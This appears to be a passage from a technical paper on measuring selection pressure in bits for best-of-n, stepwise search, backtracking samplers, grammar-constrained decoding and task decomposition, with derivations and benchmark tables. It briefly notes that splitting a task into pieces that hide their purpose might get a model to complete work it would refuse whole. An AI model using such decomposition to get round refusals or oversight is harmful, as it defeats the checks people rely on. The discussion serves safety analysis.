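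Their first score was the length of the reply, which nothing could exploit because length was the actual goal. The two curves matched for this score, and blockwise selection with n = 6 reached about the same length and divergence as best-of-50 on whole replies. By the formulas, best-of-50 allows 2.93 nats and one round of best-of-6 allows 0.96, so the divergences agree if a typical reply has about three blocks. Mudgal and colleagues report that blockwise selection can generally reduce n by up to a factor of ten.

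The results were less favourable for scores of helpfulness and harmlessness and for the quality of summaries. A larger model judged the replies. Blockwise selection improved them substantially, but at equal divergence it fell short of whole-response best-of-n, and smaller blocks generally did worse than larger ones. On helpfulness and harmlessness, it matched best-of-n when Mudgal and colleagues used the same predictor with a different base model. One likely reason for the shortfall is that scores for unfinished text were less accurate. On test data, the reward model for complete replies matched people's preferences between two finished replies 71% of the time, compared with only 63% for the models that scored unfinished text. The way Mudgal and colleagues counted bits may also explain part of the gap. They plotted the ceiling instead of the actual divergence, and the ceiling is loosest for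 very short blocks, where several of the candidates can be identical.

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025) show both sides of the trade in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*. They selected replies of up to 256 tokens from Google's Gemma 2 model, using scores for helpfulness and harmlessness. Their method puts the most weight on whichever goal is doing worse. The table gives their divergence ceilings, converted from nats to bits, and the reward on the worse of the two goals.

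| n | 16-token blocks: bits, at most | Reward | 256-token blocks: bits, at most | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.1 | 0.68 | 0.4 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 13.6 | 0.95 | 1.5 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 26.1 | 1.13 | 2.8 | 0.74 |
| 16 | 40.0 | 1.27 | 4.4 | 0.80 |

For a given n, short blocks always give a higher reward than whole replies, and four candidates per short block beat sixteen whole replies. Per bit, however, whole replies do better. With n = 16 they reach a reward of 0.80 with at most 4.4 bits, while short blocks with n = 2 reach 0.68 with at most 4.1 bits. The comparison may understate this advantage, because the published ceilings for whole replies look too high. A 256-token reply should fit in one 256-token block, for which the formula gives 2.6 bits at n = 16, not 4.4.

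A separate judge, GPT-4o, did not find that the replies got worse, although forty bits is a lot of selection on an imperfect score and could be expected to harm them. With short blocks and n = 16, the selected reply's weaker grade was better than an unselected reply's weaker grade 59% of the time. Son and colleagues saw signs of over-optimization when they chose among complete replies using the harmlessness score alone, as the win rate fell from 52.7% at n = 4 to 51.1% at n = 16. With 1,024 prompts, a change that small could be noise.

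### Search with unreliable step scores

Mathematical reasoning is a harder test because an answer is right or wrong regardless of its score. The usual scorer is a *process reward model*, which grades each step of a solution. The usual search method is *beam search*, which extends several unfinished solutions at once and keeps the highest-scoring ones after each step. The natural comparison is repeated sampling, where the model writes complete solutions with no selection between steps.

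Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, found that beam search beats repeated sampling when each method produces few solutions, but falls behind as the number grows. They used two 7-billion-parameter models and counted a problem as solved if any finished solution was correct. On grade-school problems with a process reward model, search led by more than 20 percentage points when each method produced one solution. It had fallen behind at 16 solutions and trailed by about 5 points at 32. On harder competition problems, it trailed by nearly 30 points. Search also used more compute, because it generated eight candidates at each step for every solution it kept.

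An *outcome value model* predicts whether an unfinished solution will end correctly. In between 77% and 89% of the failed searches guided by one, there was a step at which the language model had produced candidates that could still have led to the right answer, but the search discarded them all. Giving the value model more candidates did not help and sometimes made the results worse, even though more of the problems then had a good candidate available. This is what one would expect if harder selection increasingly favours the value model's mistakes.

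But the way Yu and colleagues count successes favours repeated sampling, since a user with 32 different solutions still has to pick one. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) compared the final answer each method returned. Across 23 sets of problems, best-of-8 on complete solutions got 72.7% right and the best tree search got 71.9%, a difference that was not statistically significant, although the searches generated considerably more text. The simplest search kept the top candidate at each step, which is blockwise best-of-n. Going from 6 candidates to 20 raised the maximum selection per step from 1.4 to 3.0 bits, but accuracy did not improve, going from 71.6% to 71.2%.

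Cinquin and colleagues attribute this to unreliable scores early in a solution. The correlation between the step score and the correctness of the answer was about 0.5 near the end, but about 0.37 ten steps earlier. Best-of-n on complete solutions can use just the last score, while a step-by-step search has to use the early ones.

*Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) works out the mechanism. Suppose a search keeps one candidate per step, choosing between one sound candidate and several dead ends by scores that contain random error. It goes wrong if error lifts any dead end's score above the sound candidate's. If the sound candidate's real advantage is two standard deviations of the error, this happens about 18% of the time with three dead ends and about 41% with fifteen. Adding candidates makes it more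 likely that a sound one exists, but it also gives dead ends more chances to win, and the second effect can outweigh the first when sound steps are rare. The search can't undo a wrong choice, so the risk compounds over steps. With a 2% chance of choosing a dead end at each step, about 45% of 30-step solutions go wrong.

Their experiments favor step-by-step search more than the theory might suggest. They gave two small models budgets of 16 and 64 solutions on four sets of problems. With 16 solutions, beam search trailed best-of-n in six of the eight comparisons. With 64, it led in four and trailed in three, and its position relative to best-of-n improved in seven of the eight. Yu and colleagues found the opposite trend, and the different ways of counting successes probably explain much of the disagreement. Two of the four sets have only 30 problems each, so some of these differences amount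 to only a few questions.

Joo and Klabjan's proposed remedy provides better evidence of over-optimization. They kept the model and the scorer and changed only the selection rule, so that the search prefers candidates that both score well and differ from one another. The new rule follows the score less closely, yet it had the best or joint best result in 14 of 16 settings. With one model on a set of 500 competition problems, accuracy at the larger budget rose from 66.4% to 70.2%. If ordinary beam search had been using the scores well, following them less closely should have lowered accuracy.

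Other scorers remain reliable under more search. In *Imperfect Verifiers, Exact Targets* (2026), a guided search for images was still improving at around 65,000 network evaluations, after a rival guided method had levelled off. It reached 52.0 on the score it was optimizing, compared with the rival's 45.7, and 0.778 on a separate score it had not used, compared with 0.745. Over-optimization would normally raise the first score but not the second. The result shows that a large guided search can avoid this problem, but not that it beats repeated unguided sampling, because the rival was also guided.

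A search can fail even when its scores are exact. A common way to score an unfinished output is to average the final scores over the ways the model might finish it. An opening that always leads to a fair answer can have a higher average than one that occasionally leads to an excellent answer. Rohatgi and colleagues construct a case where beam search ranks candidates by the exact average of an exponential of the final score. By the halfway point, the search has discarded every candidate with the right first step, unless the number of candidates it keeps grows exponentially with the length of the task.

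## Dependent subtasks: when stepwise selection costs extra bits

Stepwise selection can use more bits than whole-task selection when the result of one subtask affects how hard the next one is. In the five-part program, each part passed 1 time in 8 whatever came before it, but the parts of real programs are seldom this independent. A data structure chosen in the first part can make the second part easy or nearly impossible, and a developer who has already accepted the first part has to work with that choice.

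### The fewest bits that guarantee success

Let A be the set of finished outputs that meet the final requirement, and let Q(A) be the chance that an unselected output belongs to it. Whole-task selection keeps only the outputs in A, in their original proportions. This is called conditioning on success, and it gives the distribution $Q_A(y)=Q(y)/Q(A)$ for y in A.

Now take any procedure that always ends in success, however it works, and let P be the distribution of its results. Every result lies in A, so its density ratio splits into two factors:

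$$\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}=\frac{1}{Q(A)}\cdot\frac{P(y)}{Q_A(y)}$$

Taking logarithms and averaging over P gives

$$D(P\|Q)=\log_2\frac{1}{Q(A)}+D(P\|Q_A)$$

The term log<sub>2</sub>(1/Q(A)) is the number of bits whole-task selection requires, and it is the same for every procedure. The other term is a KL divergence, so it is never negative and is zero only when P equals Q<sub>A</sub>. Conditioning on success therefore guarantees success with the fewest bits. Stepwise selection with the same final requirement takes at least as many bits, and any extra bits measure how far its results are from the whole-task results.

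The identity also applies to subtask tests that are stricter than necessary. If the tests reject half of the programs that would have met the final requirement, and leave the relative proportions of the rest unchanged, stepwise selection takes one extra bit.

### An easy design and a hard one

Suppose a task has two steps. In step one the model picks design X or design Y with equal chance, and both are acceptable. Step two passes with probability 1/2 after X, but only 1/32 after Y. A complete attempt succeeds with probability

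$$Q(A)=\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac1{32}=\tfrac{17}{64}$$

Whole-task selection costs log<sub>2</sub>(64/17), or 1.91 bits. It takes 3.76 attempts on average, and at two steps each that makes about 7.5 step draws.

Another developer commits to whichever design comes up first and retries only step two. With X, step two takes 1 bit and an average of 2 draws, and with Y it takes 5 bits and an average of 32 draws. Each design comes up half the time, so the average is 3 bits and 17 draws, plus one draw for the design.

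| Procedure | Bits | Average step draws | Finished programs using X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-task selection | 1.91 | 7.5 | 94% |
| Commit to the first design | 3 | 18 | 50% |

Splitting the task raises the number of both bits and draws. Whole-task selection also selects the design, because attempts that start with Y nearly always fail, and 16 out of 17 finished programs use X. By the chain rule, its 1.91 bits are the sum of 0.68 for the design and 1.24 for step two (with rounding). The committed developer uses no bits on the design and 3 on step two. This stepwise selection makes any particular program that passes with design Y 32 times as likely as before selection, while whole-task selection makes it 3.76 times as likely.

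The difference in draws has no upper limit. If step two could never pass after Y, whole-task selection would need 8 draws on average, but the committed developer would be stuck with Y half the time and retry step two forever.

### The exact excess

Let $p_i(y_{<i})$ be the pass probability of step i, given the earlier steps that the developer has accepted. Multiply these along the path to a finished output and call the product π(y). Stepwise selection makes each accepted output 1/π(y) times as likely, so P(y) = Q(y)/π(y). If an output meets the final requirement exactly when every step passes, the excess over whole-task selection is

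$$D(P\|Q_A)=\log_2 Q(A)-\mathbb{E}_P[\log_2\pi(y)]$$

The average of π(y) over stepwise results is the sum of Q(y) over all accepted outputs, which is Q(A). So the excess can also be written as

$$D(P\|Q_A)=\log_2\mathbb{E}_P[\pi(y)]-\mathbb{E}_P[\log_2\pi(y)]$$

The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, with equality only when the quantity doesn't vary. Stepwise selection therefore requires no extra bits exactly when the product of pass probabilities is the same along every accepted path. For the two designs, the products are 1/2 and 1/32. The logarithm of their average is −1.91 and the average of their logarithms is −3, so stepwise selection requires 1.09 extra bits.

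This condition is weaker than independence. If a design makes step two twice as hard and step three twice as easy, the product is unchanged and stepwise selection needs no extra bits. It needs extra bits when a choice makes the rest of the task harder overall.

### Retry, restart, or go back part of the way

A developer can avoid the extra bits by discarding the design and drawing a new one whenever step two fails. This gives the same distribution as whole-task selection, at 1.91 bits and 7.5 draws. In the two-design example, restarting takes fewer bits and fewer draws than retrying only the failed step, whereas with the five independent parts it took the same number of bits and over 900 times as many draws.

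Long tasks usually combine the two situations. Suppose a program has ten such pairs of steps, each with its own X or Y, and the pairs don't affect one another.

| What the developer redoes after a failure | Bits | Average step draws |
|---|---|---|
| The entire program | 19.1 | about 1.6 million |
| Only the failed step | 30 | 180 |
| The pair containing the failed step | 19.1 | 75 |

Redoing the pair is best because it goes back only as far as the choice that caused the difficulty, but developers rarely know how far back that choice was.

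A developer who knew each design's prospects could avoid the problem without going back. X is 16 times as likely as Y to lead to a pass, so the developer could accept X every time and Y only 1 time in 16. This takes 1.88 draws for the design and 3.76 for step two, or 5.65 in total, and uses 1.91 bits. The extra bits therefore come from an early test that ignores how likely each acceptable version is to lead to success, not from dependence alone. However, estimates of that likelihood contain errors, which can build up over many steps.

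### Backtracking as a random walk

Rohatgi and colleagues designed their backtracking sampler, VGB, for this situation. It arranges outputs in a tree, with the empty output at the root and finished outputs at the tips. Each branch adds one step. VGB needs an estimate V(y) of the chance that an unfinished output y will end in success. For finished outputs it uses the final test, so V is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.

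From an unfinished output y, the sampler chooses among all possible next steps and one move backwards:

1. Adding step s has weight Q(s|y) × V(ys), where ys is the output with s added.
2. Erasing the latest step has weight V(y).
3. Half the time the sampler stays where it is, which helps the mathematics. Otherwise it moves at random in proportion to the weights.

Without the option to erase, this would be ordinary stepwise selection guided by V. Erasing makes the long-run results correct even when V is wrong. Multiplying all the weights at y by Q(y) doesn't affect the choice made there, and it gives adding s the weight Q(ys)V(ys), the same as erasing it from ys. Because each branch has the same weight in both directions, over a long run the sampler visits each point in proportion to the total weight of the branches that meet there. A finished output has only one branch, with weight Q(y) if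 it passes and zero if it fails. The sampler therefore visits successful outputs in exactly the proportions of Q<sub>A</sub>. Errors in V at earlier points affect how long this takes, but not the proportions. The method generalizes a random walk that Sinclair and Jerrum published in 1989.

Suppose V can't distinguish the two designs and gives each a 1/4 chance of success. From X, erasing has weight 1/4 and finishing successfully has weight 1/2, so the sampler finishes two times in three. From Y, finishing successfully has weight only 1/32, so the sampler goes back eight times in nine. If it stops at the first finished program, that program uses X 6 times in 7, and this takes 1.98 bits of selection, compared with 3 bits for the same estimates without backtracking. If it instead keeps walking for a long time before its current program is read, the successful programs found this way use X 16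 times in 17, and this takes 1.91 bits.

Rohatgi and colleagues prove how long the walk has to be. Suppose a task has H steps and V is always within a factor of 1 + ε of the true chance of success. Then, up to logarithmic factors, it is enough to take

$$H^2(1+\varepsilon)^4\log(1/\delta)$$

moves. If the sampler is at a finished output when it stops, the distribution of that output is within δ of Q<sub>A</sub> in *total variation*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of outputs. The chance of stopping at a finished output may be as low as 1/(8(1 + ε)H), so the total with repeats grows roughly as H<sup>3</sup>. A known modification brings this down to H<sup>2</sup>. Restart can take exponentially many draws in H, so the saving is large, although VGB is still slower than a single pass that never goes back.

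The guarantee is weaker if V is accurate only on average and there is no exact final test. After a number of moves that grows as H<sup>5</sup>, the probability VGB gives to most of the successful outputs can be too low, but by at most a factor proportional to H.

### What backtracking achieved in experiments

One experiment deliberately delayed the detection of errors. The model wrote random binary digits in groups of four or five, where the last digit of each group was 1 if the earlier ones contained an odd number of 1s. A string passed only if every group ended in 0. The second-to-last digit therefore determined whether a group passed, but during much of its training the estimator could recognize a failed group only after the last digit. At that stage, a sampler that never goes back gets each group wrong half the time, so with ten groups it succeeds in about 1 attempt in 1,000. VGB erased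 the bad digits and continued, and it found a passing string in less clock time. Its advantage grew with the number and size of the groups.

Another experiment used a small language model trained on balanced brackets. Given an unusual opening of round brackets, the model completed it correctly only 2.8% of the time, so guaranteeing a correct completion would take at least 5.2 bits of selection. Rohatgi and colleagues drew 3,000 completions with each method, using a trained estimator as a guide and no exact test at the end.

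| Method | Correct | Different correct completions | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 2.8% | 43 | 17 |
| Stepwise, never going back | 58.0% | 132 | 17 |
| VGB | 93.2% | 137 | 393 |
| VGB with momentum | 96.4% | 120 | 78 |
| Best of 8 at every token | 97.5% | 18 | 136 |
| Best of 32 at every token | 92.6% | 1 | 544 |

The momentum modification makes the walk wander back and forth less. Accuracy alone is a poor guide to how much selection has taken place, as the best-of-n rows show. Choosing the best of 32 candidates at every token produced only one distinct correct completion, repeatedly. The unselected model spread its few correct answers over 43 completions, so this selection procedure must be well away from Q<sub>A</sub> and use more bits than correctness requires.

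Rohatgi and colleagues added an exact final test, then compared how each method placed the opening brackets with how correct unselected completions placed them. VGB came closer than the sampler that never went back on all 12 openings they tried, with an average error of 0.25 instead of 0.39. It also took fewer steps than whole-task selection on 10 of the 12, with averages of about 416 and 604. VGB still had some error, partly because the experiments stopped at the first finished output instead of running the long walk that the proof requires. The momentum version was no more accurate than the sampler that never went back, so it seems to trade some accuracy for speed.

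These tasks are small, with outputs of at most 50 tokens. Results were more mixed with a real pre-trained model. When Qwen-2.5-0.5B wrote test cases for Python functions, VGB matched the correct distribution of lengths better than stepwise sampling did, but the two did about equally well on the types of data and the variety of test cases.

### Valid text with the wrong probabilities

The most common form of stepwise selection is probably *grammar-constrained generation*, which forces a model's output to follow the rules of a formal language such as JSON or SQL. At each step, software finds the tokens that could still lead to a valid text, sets the probability of all others to zero and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one. This *masking* has the same effect as redrawing each token until it is allowed. The finished text is always valid, but its distribution is generally not Q<sub>A</sub>.

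Rohatgi and colleagues asked a small model for a one-sentence story without the letter "e". Only 6 of 10,000 unselected responses met the requirements, so meeting them every time takes at least 10.7 bits. In one story produced with masking, a character wanted to buy "two hamburgars". The model had started a word that it couldn't finish correctly, and masking doesn't let it go back. A separate model that compared the stories in pairs judged VGB's more coherent.

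*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example small enough to work out by hand. The model writes five binary digits, each 0 or 1 with equal chance, and the valid texts are 00000 and the 16 strings that start with 1. Conditioning on validity gives each of these 17 strings a probability of 1/17. Masking allows either digit at the start but forces four more zeros after a 0, so 00000 comes up half the time. Without masking, the model would complete a valid string with probability 1 after a first digit of 1 and 1/16 after a 0. This is the same 16-to-1 ratio as for designs X and Y, so masking again takes 1.09 more bits than conditioning (2 rather than 0.91).

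Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic*, give a general formula for the distortion at a single token. The *future validity* Φ(s) of an allowed token s is the chance that the model, left unmasked after writing s, would go on to produce a valid text. The correct probability of s is proportional to Q(s)Φ(s), while masking uses Q(s) alone. If μ\* is the correct distribution of the next token and μ the masked one, then

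$$D(\mu^*\|\mu)=\mathbb{E}_{\mu^*}\left[\log_2\frac{\Phi(s)}{\bar\Phi}\right]$$

where $\bar\Phi$ is the average of Φ under masking. This measures how far the correct distribution is from the masked one, whereas the excess in bits of selection runs the other way. Alpay and Senturk (2026), in *Attention Meets Reachability*, derive the formula for that direction:

$$D(\mu\|\mu^*)=\log_2\bar\Phi-\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[\log_2\Phi(s)]$$

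It is the single-step version of the excess formula above. For the first digit of the 17-string example, the two divergences are 0.68 and 1.09 bits. Both divergences are zero exactly when every allowed token has the same future validity. Alpay and Senturk also prove that the excess at one token is at most the logarithm of the ratio between the highest and lowest future validity. This bound is loose, since for a ratio of 16 it gives 4 bits, while the largest possible excess is about 1.26 bits.

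The excess from many tokens can add up to much more than that. Nie and colleagues consider strings of 30 binary digits with at most 15 ones, written by a model that produces a 1 with probability 0.7. Masking lets the model write ones at its usual rate until it reaches the limit, then forces the remaining digits to be zeros. On average, about 8.6 digits are forced at 1.74 bits each, for a total of 14.9 bits. An unmasked string stays within the limit 1.7% of the time, so conditioning on the limit would take only 5.9 bits. Conditioning would make ones rarer from the start, lowering the probability that the first digit is 1 to 0.48.

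The distortion from masking varies widely in language models. With Qwen3-8B and JSON formats that allowed between 3 and 24 valid texts, Nie and colleagues found total variation distances of 0.17 to 0.68 between the masked and correct distributions. For balanced brackets, the distance was 0.996, close to the maximum of 1. The model almost never wrote balanced brackets without the mask, and nearly all of the correct distribution fell on the empty string, which counts as balanced. Conditioning uses the fewest bits, but a user who wanted some brackets would prefer the masked output, so the large distance matters less here.

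Özgü and colleagues measured the divergence of Mistral-7B's correct distribution from the masked one on 14 grammars for logical formulas. It averaged 0.16 and ranged from 0.006 to 0.522. They compared probabilities only for valid texts that appeared among 1,000 unmasked samples. This may understate the distortion, because masking can favour valid texts that the model would almost never write by itself.

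Correcting the distortion requires estimates of future validity, and Nie and colleagues prove that computing future validity exactly is intractable for general grammars. In a bracket task with a toy model, running eight trial continuations for each candidate token cut the total variation distance from 0.418 to 0.018, but took about 86 extra model calls per token. Looking one token ahead added almost no computation but reduced the distance only to 0.359, and it made results worse on some JSON formats. Özgü and colleagues instead trained a small predictor on information that masking software already keeps about its position in the grammar. The predictor reduced the average divergence on the 14 grammars from 0.16 to 0.04 without slowing generation. It improved results on three of four SQL queries but worsened them on the fourth, the only one that had to join tables.

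Developers can also train the model to suit the grammar. *GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) did this with Llama models on three tasks and improved masked output by 9.8 points on average. But the training changes Q, so bits measured from the new model can't be compared with those measured from the old one.

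## When splitting changes the target or the base distribution

In the comparisons so far, any output that met the final requirement counted as a success, and every part came from the same base distribution. Splitting a real task often changes both the target and the base distribution. A plan for dividing the task usually commits the developer to one kind of solution, which narrows the target and adds bits. Developers also tend to give the model each subtask in a fresh prompt, which changes the base distribution they use to count bits.

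### One route out of sixteen

Suppose there are 16 non-overlapping routes to a working program, such as 16 different designs, and an unselected attempt succeeds by each route with probability 2<sup>−15</sup>. The total probability of success is 16 × 2<sup>−15</sup>, or 2<sup>−11</sup>, so selecting on the whole task takes 11 bits. If the developer's plan fixes the route in advance, the attempt must succeed by that route, which takes 15 bits.

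The 4 extra bits are the divergence of the plan's distribution from the base distribution conditioned on success, the same excess that dependent subtasks can cause. The plan raises the planned route's share of whole-task successes from 1/16 to 1. If a route accounts for a share s of the successes, fixing it adds log<sub>2</sub>(1/s) bits. That is 1 bit for a route that half of successful attempts would take anyway, and about 10 bits for a route that 1 in 1,000 would take.

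The developer may not notice the increase, because the number of draws can fall at the same time. If the 15 bits divide evenly among five independent steps, stepwise selection takes 40 step draws on average. Although whole-task selection over all 16 routes uses fewer bits, it takes an average of 2,048 complete attempts, or 10,240 step draws.

Intermediate tests that are stricter than the final one also narrow the target. In *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025) trained a model to outline a proof as a series of lemmas (intermediate results) and then write the full proof for the proof checker Lean. The finished proofs often departed from the outline, so early in training the researchers added a reward for including every planned lemma. They found that this improved accuracy, especially on theorems that need many steps. Lean accepts any valid proof, with or without the planned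 lemmas, so the reward favours only some of the proofs that Lean would accept.

A plan can even narrow the target to nothing if it includes a false lemma, because that lemma has no proof and the developer could retry it forever. *Goedel-Code-Prover* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that splits claims about programs into lemmas and tests each one on random inputs to look for counterexamples. On three sets of problems, the system proposed and then discarded at least one lemma that failed this check in between 32% and 46% of runs. A developer can always draw up another plan, but choosing among plans is also selection, and the next section calculates how much it requires.

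### A new base distribution

In the earlier examples, the model wrote each part as a continuation of the same request, with the accepted parts in its context. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) keeps the base distribution fixed in this way in its analysis of step-by-step training, where a step may be a single token or an entire lemma.

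Systems that split tasks often change the target or the base distribution. In *Hilbert*, by Varambally, Voice and colleagues (2025), a general-purpose model writes a proof sketch with gaps, then restates each gap as a separate theorem. It adds the context the theorem needs and can leave out irrelevant assumptions. A specialized prover then works on each theorem separately. Its chance of proving a theorem may be very different from its chance of filling the same gap while writing the complete proof.

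Call the new process R. To draw from R, the developer sends each subtask prompt once, joins the first answers together and tests nothing. If P is the distribution of accepted outputs, its density ratio from the original base Q splits into two factors:

$$\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}=\frac{P(y)}{R(y)}\cdot\frac{R(y)}{Q(y)}$$

Taking logarithms and averaging over accepted outputs gives

$$D(P\|Q)=D(P\|R)+\mathbb{E}_P\left[\log_2\frac{R(y)}{Q(y)}\right]$$

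This holds as long as Q and R could both have produced every accepted output. The first term on the right is the selection the developer sees when testing subtasks. The second term measures how much more likely the prompts make the accepted outputs before any testing. It isn't a KL divergence, because the average is over P rather than R, and it is negative if the prompts make the accepted outputs less likely.

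A change of base can hide a narrower target, as in the example with 16 routes. Suppose the model takes each route equally often by default, and the new prompts tell it which route to take but change nothing else. Every program on that route becomes 16 times as likely, so the second term is 4 bits. The tests now apply only 11 bits, the same as whole-task selection over all the routes, but the total from Q is still 15 bits.

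### Ten bits or four

Suppose a model succeeds at a whole task 1 time in 1,024. A developer splits the task into two subtasks, each with its own prompt, and the model passes each one 1 time in 4, independently. Selecting a success on the whole task from Q takes 10 bits, while selecting a success on both subtasks from R takes 4 bits, 2 for each subtask.

If the accepted solutions have the same distribution either way, D(P‖Q) must still be 10 bits, so the prompts supplied the other 6. The formula gives the same result. R succeeds 1 time in 16 and Q 1 time in 1,024, and both produce the successful solutions in the same proportions, so R makes each one 64 times as likely as Q does, and the base-2 logarithm of 64 is 6.

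The number of draws falls for two reasons. The first is that selection happens in steps. If the developer had kept the original base and divided the difficulty evenly, each part would have passed 1 time in 32, and stepwise selection would have taken 64 subtask draws instead of 1,024 complete attempts, but the total would still have been 10 bits. The second is that the fresh prompts reduce the 64 draws to 8, and they account for the whole fall from 10 bits to 4.

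The prompts may also change which solutions the developer gets. If they lead to a style of solution found in only 1 in 8 whole-task successes, the total from Q rises to 13 bits, of which the prompts supply 9. The total can't fall below 10 bits, the minimum for guaranteed success.

### Where the six bits went

On one reading, the reduction to 4 bits is real. Q isn't special, since it is just what the model does with one particular prompt. Developers don't count bits from random typing, even though training has moved the model very far from it, because they can observe how the trained model behaves. R is also an ordinary unselected process, so a developer can run it thousands of times, inspect the results and measure how often they are harmful. The outputs the developer uses are then only 4 bits of selection away from a process they have measured.

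The other reading is that the bits have only moved into the prompts. In an extreme case, a developer could make 1,024 attempts at the whole task, find one that passes, and paste it into a new prompt with an instruction to copy it. The new process succeeds every time, so it counts as zero bits, yet its output is exactly what 10 bits of selection produced. Ordinary subtask prompts also contain decisions about how to solve the task, though less blatantly. A person or another model made those decisions for this particular task, and nobody has vetted the resulting process. Any trust people have in Q comes from experience with the model's usual behaviour, and it doesn't automatically extend to R. For instance, a model might object to a whole task but complete each piece of it if the pieces don't reveal their purpose.

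Both readings use the formula and describe the same finished outputs. They differ only in which number to compare with a budget. A budget is useful only if the base is trustworthy, so the choice depends on what people know about R.

The developer can get the most direct evidence by sampling from R without selection and inspecting the samples with a check that is not used to accept outputs. If 3,000 runs contain nothing harmful, the harm rate is probably below 1 in 1,000 (with 95% confidence). But 3,000 runs of R take more compute than the 1,024 whole-task attempts that the developer was trying to avoid. The measurement is worth that compute only if it covers many tasks, for example because the same fixed template generates all of their prompts. If the developer instead writes new prompts for each task, or rewrites them whenever a subtask fails, each R is different, and a measurement of the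 first is much weaker evidence about the later ones.

Where whole-task selection is practical, the developer can also collect accepted solutions from both procedures and compare them. If they look alike, the accepted outputs are about 10 bits from Q as well as 4 bits from R, and someone who trusts Q but not R can still use the 10-bit figure. If they differ, the prompts have also changed which solutions come out, and the total from Q is higher than 10 bits.

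The developer can sometimes estimate the second term of the formula directly, because a language model assigns a probability to any text. The developer computes the probability of each accepted solution under the original prompt and under the subtask prompts, then averages the logarithm of the ratio. This is harder for models that reason before they answer, because the probability of an answer is then a sum over every line of reasoning that could have led to it.

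### Evidence from theorem proving

Stepwise selection needs a reliable test for every part, and formal proofs come close to having one. Lean checks each lemma, checks that the lemmas together imply the theorem, and checks the finished proof. Researchers have also published many pass rates with and without splitting. These rates are hard to convert into bits because the target, the base distribution and the budget usually change together.

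Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Formal Math Problems by Decomposition and Iterative Reflection*, describe a problem from the 2019 International Mathematical Olympiad in enough detail for a rough estimate. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to prove it directly in 1,024 calls. The model then split the problem into 83 sub-problems and solved them in about 4 calls each, or roughly 332 in total.

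The model saw Lean's error messages after each failure, so its calls weren't independent draws, but treating them as independent gives two rough estimates. The 1,024 failures would suggest that a direct attempt succeeds less than 1 time in 340, so whole-task selection needs at least 8.4 bits. An average of 4 calls per sub-problem implies at most 2 bits each, or 166 in total, and less if some sub-problems are much harder than others. The two figures are compatible because the first is a minimum for success by any route, counted from Q, while the second is a maximum for success by one planned route, counted from R. As with the Towers of Hanoi, a split task could therefore use far more selection than anyone could apply to complete attempts.

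Most other results are pass rates over a set of problems. The table compares results on miniF2F, a set of 244 competition problems, and Verina, a set of 189 tasks that require proofs about small programs.

| Prover | Complete proofs | Split into subgoals | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, miniF2F | 49.1% with 16,384 samples | 95.9% with up to 16,384 calls | Zhou and colleagues |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, miniF2F | 74.6% with 4 samples, 92.2% with 8,192 | 99.2% with up to 11,300 calls | Varambally and colleagues |
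| GPT-OSS-120B, Verina | 20.1% | 44.9%, compute not matched | Li and colleagues |

The first row implies that splitting solved at least 114 problems that 16,384 complete attempts had not. Whole-task selection probably needs more than 12 bits for each of these. By the same reasoning, the second row gives at least 17 problems that probably need more than 11 bits each. There is no matching figure for the split proofs because calculating it would require the pass probability of every lemma. The finished proofs of Li and colleagues' own model contain about 14 lemmas on average. Selecting a passing proof for every lemma would take 14 bits if each lemma passed half the time and 29 bits if each passed a quarter of the time.

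The choice of budget also changes how large the benefit looks. Varambally and colleagues report a gain of 24.6 percentage points over the prover alone with only four attempts. The gain is 7 points when the prover has 8,192 attempts. They note that a simple count of independent attempts can't capture their system's effort, because the system decides where to use its calls as it runs.

Some of the gain comes from the model that writes the plan. On PutnamBench, a harder set of 660 university competition problems, Varambally and colleagues kept the same prover and changed the general-purpose model that plans and restates the subgoals. The system solved 88 problems with GPT-OSS-120B and 462 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The planning model also proves some subgoals itself, so not all of this difference comes from the prompts. Still, the result fits the second reading, in which much of the work moves into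 the plan and the prompts.

Li and colleagues' comparison on Verina gives more support to the first reading. GPT-OSS-120B wrote both the plans and the proofs, so no stronger model supplied the answers, yet its pass rate more than doubled. Part of that increase may come from the extra compute.

Prompts can have large effects without any splitting. Ren and colleagues gave the same 671-billion-parameter model two prompts, one asking for the proof straight away and the other asking it to reason first. The test and the number of samples were also the same, which makes this a much cleaner change of base distribution.

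| Samples per problem | Proof straight away | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.5% | 61.9% |
| 32 | 73.8% | 82.4% |
| 1,024 | 76.7% | 86.6% |
| 8,192 | 78.3% | 88.9% |

With reasoning, 32 samples solve more problems than 8,192 samples do without it. Each sample is about nine times as long with reasoning, but the 32 samples still total about 29 times less text. Counting only the selection among samples would suggest that the reasoning prompt had made many theorems several bits easier.

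The second term of the formula can also have the opposite effect. Ren and colleagues tried the same two prompts on a 7-billion-parameter version of the model. With 1,024 samples on PutnamBench, it solved 23 problems when it wrote the proof straight away and 11 when it reasoned first.

Adding useful facts to the prompt has a similar effect. In *Lean Graph Search for Formal Theorem Proving*, Xu, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave a prover relevant lemmas from Lean's mathematical library after each failed attempt. With the same number of turns, the prover's pass rates were up to 40% higher with the lemmas than without them. Many systems that split proofs also look up lemmas, so their gains come from both techniques. In Varambally and colleagues' system, the lookup raised the miniF2F pass rate from 97.9% to 99.2% and cut the average number of calls to the planning model from 862 to 548.

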